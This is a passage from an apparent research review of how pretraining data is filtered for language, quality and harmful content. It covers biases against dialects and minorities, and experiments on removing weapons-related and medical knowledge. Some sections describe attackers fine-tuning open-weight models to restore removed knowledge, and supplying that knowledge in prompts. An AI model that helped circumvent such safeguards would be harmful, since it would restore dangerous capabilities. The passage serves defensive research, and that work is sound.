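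Recent pipelines have reduced the problem without solving it. Penedo and colleagues compiled lists of words that are common in one language and rare in all others. For about a third of the languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of these words. In those languages the team dropped such documents, unless the web address suggested the right language. Speakers then checked 2,000 documents in each of three languages:

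| Language | Precision before word lists | Precision after | Correct documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

Word lists have to come from clean text. The same team noticed that Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million speakers, had two terabytes of text, most of it English and German. A filter that required common Dagbani words removed very little of it. The team had drawn those words from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where many articles are untranslated copies of English ones, so the list included English words. After the team cleaned the Wikipedia text and rebuilt the list, the filter removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani. Classifiers are often trained on Wikipedia too, which may be why the English pages were labeled Dagbani.

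In newer corpora, the share of text with the wrong language label depends heavily on the language. Fluent speakers inspected samples from *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a large multilingual collection, in 23 languages and found few wrong labels except in Bosnian, which was mostly Serbian, and Asturian, which often contained Spanish. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) examined the same collection's text labeled as Lombard, an endangered language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. Only 12 of 100 sampled entries were usable, and most of the rest were in other languages, including relatives such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. The *HPLT 3.0* team chose which languages to inspect based on which speakers it could find, so its results are probably poor evidence about languages as small as Lombard.

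A corpus can also have accurate language labels but little useful text. In another collection, CulturaX, none of the sampled Lombard entries was in the wrong language, but 93% were boilerplate, mostly short Wikipedia articles that bots had written about towns and stations. CulturaX has under 5,000 Lombard entries, while the noisier *HPLT 3.0* has 1.6 million. If the samples are representative, *HPLT 3.0* contains roughly 190,000 usable Lombard entries and CulturaX a few hundred, but using the 190,000 requires a reliable way to find them.

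Slovak, which has five million speakers, has much cleaner data. The agent's rule for finding Czech text mislabeled as Slovak matched 0.12% of the documents in FineWeb2, and a native speaker judged about half of a sample of 17 to be defective. The word-list check never applied to Slovak because too few of its documents looked contaminated. Šuppa and colleagues do not know how much Czech the rule missed, so the true share could be higher.

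Standard tests overstate the classifiers' accuracy. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, collected 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, labeled by volunteers, most of whom spoke the language they labeled. They scored eight classifiers by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. On the languages it supports, GlotLID scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text. Part of the gap may come from the two tests covering different languages. On the other hand, existing classifiers had selected the web text, so the test was missing pages that no classifier recognizes.

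General-purpose language models could not easily replace dedicated language identifiers. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.8 on 76 widely supported languages, while GlotLID scored 93.5. On African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6. Some of GlotLID's lead may come from its training on Bible translations, which also appear in the tests. Newer models may do better, but cost is still an obstacle. Šuppa and colleagues estimate that classifying all 26.5 million Slovak documents with Claude Sonnet 5 would cost between $12,000 and $90,000. They instead used the model to find patterns and write simple rules, at under $3 per run. The rules check the whole corpus in less than a second.

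Basic checks take even less effort. Kreutzer and colleagues found that people who don't speak a language can often spot the problems in a sample of 100 lines. Running a second classifier also helps identify mislabeled documents. All the documents flagged as Czech or mixed in the Slovak audit were among the 3% on which at least one other classifier disagreed with the pipeline's label.

### Dialects and mixed-language text

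Language classifiers learn mostly from edited text, such as Wikipedia, government documents and the Bible. People writing in a dialect use different words and spellings, so their text contains fewer of the n-grams that the classifier associates with the language. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that even English classifiers do worse on social media posts and non-standard varieties. A developer who raises the score cutoff to remove foreign text will tend to remove some dialect text too, and quality classifiers may remove more later.

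Finished corpora offer only suggestive evidence that language classifiers miss text in some varieties. Of the *HPLT 3.0* samples that were actually in Lombard, Signoroni and Rychlý assigned only 3% to eastern spelling systems. The classifier may have missed eastern text, but eastern speakers may also publish less of it. Telling these explanations apart would require eastern Lombard pages gathered without a classifier.

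Some dialect text has no single correct label. The volunteers for *CommonLID* gave 2,043 lines two different labels, and in 1,218 cases both labels were kinds of Arabic. When either Standard Arabic or Egyptian Arabic would be a reasonable label, a classifier may split its score between them, and the page can then fail the cutoff for both. Penedo and colleagues attribute the very low precision for Moroccan Arabic to a different problem, its poor representation in GlotLID's training text.

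Language cutoffs can also exclude pages that mix languages. A page that is half Hindi and half English might score about 0.5 for each and fail a cutoff of 0.65 for both. One remedy is to label smaller pieces. Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026), in *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, built a corpus for South Africa's eleven official written languages by classifying both documents and lines and keeping the parts in any of the eleven. This saves the usable parts of a mixed page, but short lines give a classifier less evidence, and a sentence that switches language halfway still has no single correct label. Caswell and colleagues were stricter, keeping a sentence only if its label matched that of the whole page. This reduced noise but, as they acknowledge, may have removed usable text from multilingual pages.

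Whether mixed text is a defect depends on what the model is for. The Slovak audit counted documents that switch between Czech and Slovak as errors, which makes sense for a corpus of standard Slovak. But people who switch languages in conversation may want a model that can follow them, and such a model needs examples of mixed text in its training data. None of these studies compared a model trained with the dialect or mixed text to one trained without it, so the size of the effect on behavior is unknown.

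### Languages the classifier does not know

People speak more than 7,000 languages, and even GlotLID recognizes only about a quarter of them. A page in a language the classifier doesn't know can score low for every language and be discarded, or score high for a related language and be mislabeled. Most of the text that Caswell and colleagues collected as Uyghur was Kazakh or Kyrgyz in Arabic script. Their classifier had learned those two languages only in Cyrillic, so Uyghur was the closest match. GlotLID reduces this kind of error by using a separate label for each script a language is written in. It also has labels for unsupported scripts and common kinds of noise, such as wrongly decoded text, to keep such pages out of real languages' corpora.

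The gap is hard to close because developers use existing classifiers to find the text for training better ones. At the events where volunteers labeled pages for *CommonLID*, some had little to label because existing classifiers had found hardly any documents in their languages.

A classifier can also be trained on too narrow a range of text. For many rare languages, the only clean training text is a Bible translation, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that GlotLID is biased toward religious text when it labels web pages. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 1,320 of them more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model that learned a language from such a corpus would have seen little everyday conversation or practical advice in that language. The skew comes partly from the classifier's bias and partly from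 the limited range of text that people have published online in these languages.

### Foreign text in English corpora

The filter for an English corpus also lets some foreign text through. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) linked this leakage to the surprising ability of models trained on supposedly English text to handle tasks in other languages. A foreign share below 1% can still amount to hundreds of millions of tokens. In a training run of 1.2 trillion tokens, the size that Zhao and colleagues used, half a percent would be 6 billion. The entire training set of MzansiText, which covers eleven languages, has only 3.8 billion.

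Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, may be another example. Akhlaghi and colleagues describe it as trained purely on English. Before they trained it on any Persian, it scored between 35% and 37% on three Persian multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Leaked Persian text could explain the difference, but so could clues such as numbers in the answers. Tracing the data through Microsoft's training text could help settle the question.

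Unplanned abilities matter for safety because developers may not test for them. A team that believes its model knows only English has little reason to check how it responds to a harmful request in Persian. The pipeline's harmful-content filters may also have worked only in English, which would have left the leaked text largely unchecked. Both concerns are inferences from how pipelines work, and neither the Persian results nor the leakage figures test them.

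### Language coverage and safety behavior

A model might decline harmful requests less reliably in a language because little text exists in it, or because the pipeline lost or mislabeled the text that does exist. None of the studies in this section measured refusals, and Penedo and colleagues note that their benchmarks do not cover bias either. Errors in language identification could plausibly weaken safety behavior, since a mislabeled page goes through filters built for another language, but these experiments provide no direct evidence of this.

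Scarcity of text is often the larger factor. In MzansiText, isiNdebele has about 0.8 million training tokens and Afrikaans has 2.5 billion. Afrikaans has about six times as many first-language speakers as isiNdebele but about 3,000 times as much text, and changing the classifier's cutoff is unlikely to close that gap. The counts still reflect some classifier errors, because Lombard and colleagues built the corpus partly from collections that had already gone through language identification. When the team limited English and Afrikaans to a quarter of the training text each to rebalance the languages, the model did worse on later tasks.

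A developer can estimate how much the classifier contributes to a shortage of text in a language by collecting text known to be in that language, for example from local newspapers and forums, and measuring how much of it passes the language filter. If nearly all of it passes, the shortage comes from the crawl or the web itself. The unfiltered copy of FineWeb2 is of limited use for this because Penedo and colleagues made it after applying the language cutoffs.

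Measuring how language sorting affects safety would require training two models that differ only in how their pretraining text was sorted by language, with identical post-training. Speakers of the affected language would then give both models the same harmful requests. Comparing one finished model's refusals in English and isiNdebele cannot isolate the effect of sorting, because the two languages also differ in the amount of pretraining text, the amount of post-training and the quality of the translated requests.

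## Filtering for quality

Many pages in the right language are still of little use for training because they consist of product names, menu links or advertising copy written for search engines. Developers remove such pages with two kinds of quality filters, and many pipelines use both. Heuristic rules test properties that a program can count, such as the number of words or the share of symbols. Classifiers score a page by how closely its wording resembles text that the developer considers good.

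### Heuristic rules

Google built C4, an English corpus, by applying filtering rules to the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the main rules. Google deleted every line that lacked closing punctuation or had fewer than three words. It then discarded documents that had fewer than five sentences, contained "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, or included any word from a public blocklist of obscene and offensive terms.

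DeepMind's rules for Gopher set limits on document length, average word length, repetition and symbols. They also require a page to contain at least two of eight common words, which *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists as "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". Ordinary English prose nearly always meets this condition, but a list of products often doesn't.

Rules need little computation, and a developer can see which one removed a page. But rules test only the form of a text, so a fluent but worthless page can pass all of them, as the Slovak content farm in FineWeb2 did.

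### Classifiers

A classifier learns from examples of text to keep and text to drop. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from popular Reddit posts as good examples, and random Common Crawl pages as bad ones. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description, using 240 million words of each kind. It computes

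score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …))

where each *x* measures how often a word or short phrase occurs in the page, each *w* is a learned weight, and *b* is a constant. The score lies between 0 and 1. The rebuilt filter was right about 91.7% of held-out text. That figure shows that it can tell the reference sources from random web pages, which is a different matter from judging whether a page is accurate or useful.

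Newer classifiers use other reference text. To build FineWeb-Edu, an English web corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, developers had Meta's Llama 3 70B model rate sample pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. The classifier behind DCLM, another English corpus, learned to recognize text that resembles instructions and explanatory answers. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer et al., 2026) extends both to more than 100 languages. The researchers machine-translated about 5 million web documents into English, scored the translations with the English classifiers, and trained a small neural network to predict those scores from the original text. They kept the top 10% of documents in each language.

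A classifier can also pick up features that its developers never intended. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier whose good examples came from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers. The classifier gave higher scores to short texts, and this bias disappeared only when the researchers chose bad examples similar in length to the good ones. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter instead gives higher scores to long texts.

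### A forum post and a textbook paragraph

Consider two texts on the same subject, each as a page of its own. The first is a forum post:

> chain kept slipping on me all week lol. turns out it was just worn. got a new one for 12 bucks, smooth again. check yours b4 u ride!!

The second could come from a textbook:

A bicycle chain transfers force from the pedals to the rear wheel. Each link turns on a steel pin. As friction wears the pins away, the distance between the links increases. The chain then no longer fits the teeth of the sprocket and may slip under load. Riders should replace a chain that has stretched by about one percent.

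| Test | Forum post | Textbook paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| C4: closing punctuation, at least three words per line | Passes | Passes |
| C4: at least five sentences | Fails (4) | Passes (5) |
| C4: no word on the blocklist | Passes | Passes |
| Gopher: at least 50 words | Fails (28) | Passes (65) |
| Gopher: at least two of the eight common words | Fails (0) | Passes (5) |
| Classifier of the GPT-3 type | Probably scores low | Probably scores higher |
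| Classifier for educational value | Probably scores low | Probably scores high |

The post fails three rules, although its advice is sound. It might pass on a page with forty other comments, because the rules apply to the whole page.

The classifier rows are estimates. Gururangan and colleagues scored 10,000 opinion articles from school newspapers and found that each doubling of length raised the score by about 9 percentage points, while first- or second-person pronouns lowered it by 5. By those figures, the textbook paragraph would score about 16 points higher than the post, before accounting for any difference in vocabulary. The DCLM classifier's scores are harder to predict because its examples of good text include answers from a Reddit forum for plain-language explanations.

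C4's filters can also remove textbook material. Its punctuation rule deletes a formula on its own line, and its blocklist includes the word "sex", so it removes an entire biology page that mentions sex chromosomes.

### The case for strong filtering

Strong filtering can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation. Sabolčec and colleagues summarize earlier results for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, in which models trained on the selected text matched the baseline with as little as a tenth of the tokens and beat it with the same number. In their own runs with 1-billion-parameter models, models trained on selected text clearly outperformed those trained on text filtered only by rules, across English and 20 other languages. This held even when the classifier selecting the text had been trained only on English examples. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction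 and Refinement Pipeline)*, cite a 7-billion-parameter DCLM model that scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 points more than the earlier open model MAP-Neo, with 40% less computation.

Much of the text a classifier removes is also of little value. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes the 25 highest-scoring samples for each of its classifiers as well structured and full of information, and the 25 lowest-scoring as poorly written or uninformative. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* attributes the benefit of filtering to removing the worst text. The remaining text did not have to resemble the good examples for the model to improve. If so, a developer can get much of the benefit without forcing the whole corpus into one style. The savings can also go toward a larger model or longer training, which may help people whose writing is rare in the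 corpus.

In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested selection at a larger scale, during the second stage of training a 30-billion-parameter model. Training on the full mixture of about 2 trillion tokens raised the model's MMLU score from 71.2% to 75.6%. Training on a 200-billion-token mixture that included only a selected subset of the web text raised it to 74.3%, about 70% of the gain with a tenth of the tokens.

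Their selection method ranks documents by how closely their word frequencies match those of benchmark questions. In smaller experiments, they trained six 1.34-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu text, three on a random sample and three on the 20% of documents that best matched seven benchmarks. Selecting the matching documents raised the average score on those seven benchmarks from 59.1% to 61.9%. On four other benchmarks, the average rose from 42.6% to 43.4%, which is within the variation between runs. A gain on a benchmark can therefore come partly from familiar vocabulary. Quality classifiers do not usually target benchmarks so directly, but some do. Gowtham and colleagues compared four classifiers, and the one that performed best ranks pages by their resemblance to benchmark questions.

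Kim and colleagues also compared whole corpora, training 3.36-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens each. DCLM or FineWeb-Edu led on six of eight benchmarks, but the older C4 beat both on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. On every benchmark, the corpus whose word frequencies were closest to the benchmark's scored highest. Because the corpora differ in many other ways, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of word frequencies.

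The best share of text to keep also varies with the available computation, according to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. This is consistent with Reflection's finding that larger models did best with more quality tiers.

### Whose text older filters removed

The best-known studies of what filters discard examine C4's blocklist and GPT-3-style classifiers, which newer classifiers have largely replaced in recent open corpora. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a copy made without the blocklist. The list, written to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions, removed 30 million of 395 million documents. This was about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. Only 31% of a sample of the removed documents fell into largely sexual groups. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

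The team then estimated each document's variety of English with a program trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents labeled African American English and 32% of those labeled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labeled White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual.

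Gururangan and colleagues applied their rebuilt GPT-3 filter to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. They linked each school to data on its area and used regression, a method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from areas that were wealthier, more urban or better educated. Each effect was small. The average score rose by one percentage point with a doubling of local home values, a fourfold increase in school size, or a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a college degree. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

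The subject of an article mattered much more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The scores had little to do with other ideas of quality. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored about as high as those from reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning plays and poetry scored lower than fan fiction.

Lucy and colleagues extended the question to 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They extracted each creator's interests, occupation and location from that page, then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from the same site. Gopher's rules removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites but 19% of pages from law sites. They also removed 42% of pages by jewelry designers but 16% of pages by counsellors. Many of the removed pages listed products and probably relied on pictures.

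The classifiers gave higher scores to pages that resembled their reference text. One trained on pages linked from Reddit ranked 43% of game developers' pages in the top 10% of all pages and 31% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom 10%. Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', although the researchers had expected organizations to do better. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and the filter scores of its pages. They tested each filter alone, so the losses from a full pipeline could differ.

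### Evidence on current filters

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) provide the closest replication on recent filters, though they studied dialect rather than income or occupation. They ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on two equal sets of web pages, one labeled African American Language and the other White Mainstream English. Thirteen scored the African American Language pages lower. Of the corpora they examined, FineWeb-Edu had the smallest share of documents with that label, 0.0009%. The share was about 0.03% in FineWeb, the larger corpus from which FineWeb-Edu was drawn, so selecting for educational value seems to have cut it roughly thirtyfold.

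The labels are unreliable, however. Deas and colleagues used the same program as the earlier C4 study and asked three native speakers of African American Language to read C4 documents it had labeled. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of documents the program gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those it rated above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The removal figures therefore combine the loss of everyday dialect writing with the loss of web pages about hip-hop, in unknown proportions.

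A second test avoided much of this problem by using text from known sources. Eleven of the 16 filters gave higher scores to transcripts of natural speech in the dialect than to tweets or song lyrics. Few such transcripts exist online, so the sources a developer collects may matter more than the filter.

Keeping every labeled document would not represent speakers well either. The readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with dialect features probably did not come from native speakers, and most of those seemed to be machine-generated. They also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, although they rarely agreed on which ones.

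Bilibili, the Chinese video company behind the *Index SLM Technical Report*, cleaned most of its 2.8 trillion tokens with rules rather than classifiers, to prevent "avoidable model-induced bias". It trained classifiers only for text that rules could not handle reliably, using labels from its own larger model, and applied them cautiously. The reasoning is plausible, because a classifier can spread one model's preferences through an entire corpus without anyone noticing. But Bilibili reports no experiment comparing the two approaches, and rules have biases too. A word list caused the 42% loss in C4, and counting rules caused the 47% loss of fashion pages.

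Gowtham and colleagues report that the team behind Nemotron-CC, a web corpus from Nvidia, did the opposite and stopped applying heuristic rules to pages its classifiers had rated highly. This kept more text without lowering model performance. Reflection similarly found that standard rules would have removed most of the math, code and science text it had selected.

### Effects on what a model knows

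None of these studies of whose text gets removed compared a model trained with a filter to one trained without it. They show that text is lost, but any harm to its writers or the models' users is inferred. Dodge and colleagues state that models will perform poorly on text from and about minorities as a direct result of the blocklist, but they did not test this.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) filtered C4 at four levels of strictness, using a classifier that Google had used for its PaLM model. They also made a version without the highest-scoring text, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. After identical further training, they tested each model on questions from several fields. The table shows the percent change in performance relative to a model trained on all of C4.

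| Text kept | All questions | Biomedical | Wikipedia | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +2.5 | +6.1 | +1.2 | −2.2 |
| 84% | +1.0 | +3.7 | −1.2 | −4.0 |
| 73% | +1.2 | +1.8 | −0.3 | −3.5 |
| 46% | +0.7 | +1.7 | −1.2 | −6.7 |
| 73%, best text removed | −3.1 | −2.2 | −5.0 | +2.1 |

The mildest filter gave the best average, and even the strictest did slightly better than no filter. Results on questions about books fell at every level of filtering, most of all at the strictest, although books were among the classifier's examples of good text. These results improved when the researchers removed the highest-scoring text instead. The team had 28 models across all its experiments, roughly one per setting, so a one-point difference means little. The decline on books is more convincing because it appears at all four levels.

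Later runs suggest that the choice of classifier affects what a model is good at. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares a model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu with one trained on 350 billion tokens of DCLM. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on tests of academic and scientific knowledge, and the DCLM model did better on tests of everyday common sense. A model trained on a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM came close to the better of the two on most of the tests. The two corpora differ in more than their classifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the classifier's effect.

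Results outside English are less settled. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports that training on text chosen with DCLM's reference examples improved benchmark scores, while text chosen with FineWeb-Edu's gave about the same scores as unfiltered text. Sabolčec and colleagues found the two types of reference examples nearly equal across English and 20 other languages, with average scores of 40.9% and 41.4%. The studies built their classifiers differently, which may explain the disagreement.

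Sabolčec and colleagues also tested whether their filtering reduced local knowledge, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. Models trained on their filtered data did no worse on benchmarks of regional and cultural knowledge than models trained on data from existing multilingual filters. This result is reassuring about factual knowledge, but a model can know a region's festivals and still misread its dialect. None of these experiments tested models on requests written by speakers of the affected dialects.

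### The text a tokenizer learns from

Filtering can also affect a model through its tokenizer. If a developer builds the vocabulary from filtered text, informal spellings may be too rare to get their own tokens. "Doing" might then be one token and "doin" two, so the model has to learn the meaning of "doin" from its parts.

In *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) measured how the text used to build a tokenizer's vocabulary affects a language model. They built three BPE vocabularies, one each from medical abstracts, Wikipedia and Twitter, then trained a 110-million-parameter model with each vocabulary on the same mixed text. The Twitter vocabulary has a single token for "lmao", while the other two split it into three.

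On tasks that depend on meaning, including versions with simulated typos and dialect grammar, the Twitter, medical abstract, and Wikipedia models all averaged between 76.1% and 76.2%. On tasks that depend on form, such as deciding whether two texts have the same author, the Twitter model averaged 63.4%, the medical abstract model 63.0%, and the Wikipedia model 62.8%. The Twitter model's lead was clearest on the authorship task, where it scored 83.4% and the other two scored about 81.8%. The rules for splitting text into word-like pieces before BPE begins had a much larger effect. Depending on the rules used, averages on the tasks that depend on form ranged from 57.2% to 63.4%.

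A vocabulary learned from formal text therefore did little harm in these tests. But the models were small and only classified text, and all three had seen plenty of informal writing in training. A quality filter that removed informal writing from both the vocabulary sample and the training text could do more harm.

### Quality filters and toxic output

Quality filtering can also change behavior that matters for safety. Longpre and colleagues gave their models prompts designed to elicit offensive text about gender, race and religion, and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity classifier. Models trained on quality-filtered text produced more toxic continuations than the model trained on all of C4, but they were also better at recognizing toxic text. Removing toxic text from the training data reduced both the toxicity of the continuations and the ability to recognize toxic text.

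Part of the explanation may be that polished prose can still be offensive. In the corpora the team studied, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low ones. Books in particular combined well-edited sentences with profanity and sexual content. A filter that favors polished prose can therefore raise the share of such text. This can explain at most part of the effect, because removing the text with the highest quality scores also made toxic output more common, and Longpre and colleagues have no explanation for that result. They tested models without safety training, so the size of the effect in a finished assistant is unknown.

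## Filtering out harmful content

Harmful-content filters can remove text even if it is accurate and well written. Some target dangerous knowledge, such as laboratory methods that could help someone make a biological weapon. Others target text that could teach a model bad conduct, such as abuse and slurs. Because developers use this step specifically to change behavior, researchers have measured its behavioral effects more directly than those of any earlier step.

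### Keywords, classifiers and thresholds

Running a neural network over hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of compute, so a filter often starts with a keyword search. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter of this kind to remove text about biology that could be misused. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on such biology. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in these papers rather than in papers on general biology. The final list has 6,178 terms, including "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". About 92% of web documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks.

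On a test set, the keyword stage caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The second figure is probably much lower on the web, because targets are rare among web pages but made up about a third of the test set.

In the second stage, a small classifier estimates the probability that each flagged document is harmful. Its labeled examples were mostly scientific papers, so the team also rewrote some of them as lectures, articles and exam questions to help the classifier recognize the same material in other forms. The classifier scores long documents in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk's score exceeds the threshold.

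A low threshold catches more harmful text but also removes more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105, which rejects any document that the classifier rates as having about a 1% or greater chance of being harmful. In the final phase of training, which used more scientific text, this removed 4.96% of documents. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%, and the keyword list alone would have removed 9.36%. In the main web corpus of 410 million documents, the keyword list flagged about 35 million, and the classifier rated only about 4 million of those above 0.5. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

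A classifier that does well on test documents can still make a poor filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared six ways of detecting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labeled documents, so they generated some with Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, classified these best, with an F1 score of 0.96, while a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried it as a second step after the small model. A model trained on the resulting text knew slightly more about weapons than one trained on unfiltered text, whereas filtering with the small classifier alone reduced this knowledge. The team suspects this happened because real web pages differ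 too much from the generated test documents.

Developers sometimes reuse filters from earlier models. According to OpenAI's 2025 model card for gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable models, the company reused the weapons filters from GPT-4o, released more than a year earlier. Any gaps in those filters would have carried over. The risks were also different, because GPT-4o ran only on servers where OpenAI could monitor its use, while people can run gpt-oss on their own computers. Outsiders can't judge how well the filters suited the new models, since developers who mention such filters rarely describe what the filters removed.

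### Removing dangerous knowledge

To test their filter, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with different filters in the main and final phases of training. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so the team made one version without the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they did not show the model the options together, and checked which answer it gave the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

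| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

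When the answer options were hidden, every model trained on filtered data scored about as well as guessing. Adding the classifier kept many harmless documents in the training data and reduced protection only slightly. General knowledge barely changed, although a broad test like MMLU could fail to detect lost knowledge of a narrow, legitimate subject such as vaccine production.

The more important test was whether the effect of filtering would survive further training. Anyone who downloads a model can do this, and safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred training steps. The team trained its filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of papers the filter had targeted, and the models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps. In the team's tests, circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful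 material, failed quickly even when the further training used only Wikipedia text.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 10,000 training steps can probably run more. They argue that good training data would be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. It is unknown how much an attacker could achieve with a less carefully assembled collection of papers.

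Filtering also can't prevent a model from using information that someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on paper abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defenses withstood both further training and a supplied abstract. A model with a search tool could therefore find what its pretraining left out. The team counters that a person with the same search tool could also find it, so the model may add little.

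Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect at Anthropic. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, with and without the filter. Accuracy on WMDP's weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing scores 25%, they describe this as a 33% reduction:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

By the same measure, the best filter in the table above removed half of the multiple-choice knowledge, though the models and questions differ. Anthropic's filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, coding or prose, but the math results were too noisy to interpret. When the team made the filter too aggressive, performance on ordinary chemistry and biology fell most. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so we can learn little from the experiment about how the filter would work on a model that knows the subject well. Chen and colleagues left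 for future work the question of whether the filter's effect would survive further training.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole page, even if only one paragraph is harmful. But models can learn from short passages. OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore tested a filter that works on individual tokens. The models in the study were too small to show real weapons skills, so the filter was used to try to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping knowledge of biology.

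To get examples of medical tokens, the researchers used a tool that breaks down the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 9B model into thousands of features, and identified 600 that respond to medical text. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels. It uses the text on both sides of each token, because "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.

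Rathi and Radford used the labels to either mask or remove medical tokens. Masking leaves the tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each one with a neutral placeholder, so the model never sees it. Both methods preserved more biology ability than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removal left the filtered model predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

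This measure favors token filtering, which directly stops the model from training on the predictions being scored. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on medical exam questions, and the filtered models scored near chance on two of the three question sets. In a free-form answer to a health question, one filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and left scores in other subjects unchanged.

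Token removal also resisted further training better than RMU, a leading method for making a finished model forget a subject. In the largest model, restoring the lost medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering as after RMU. However, larger models needed less retraining to recover the ability, relative to their original training.

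When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A lower threshold can make up for a weak classifier, but it also removes useful text and lowers the model's performance overall. A much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that any filter misses, but Rathi and Radford did not train models large enough to test this.

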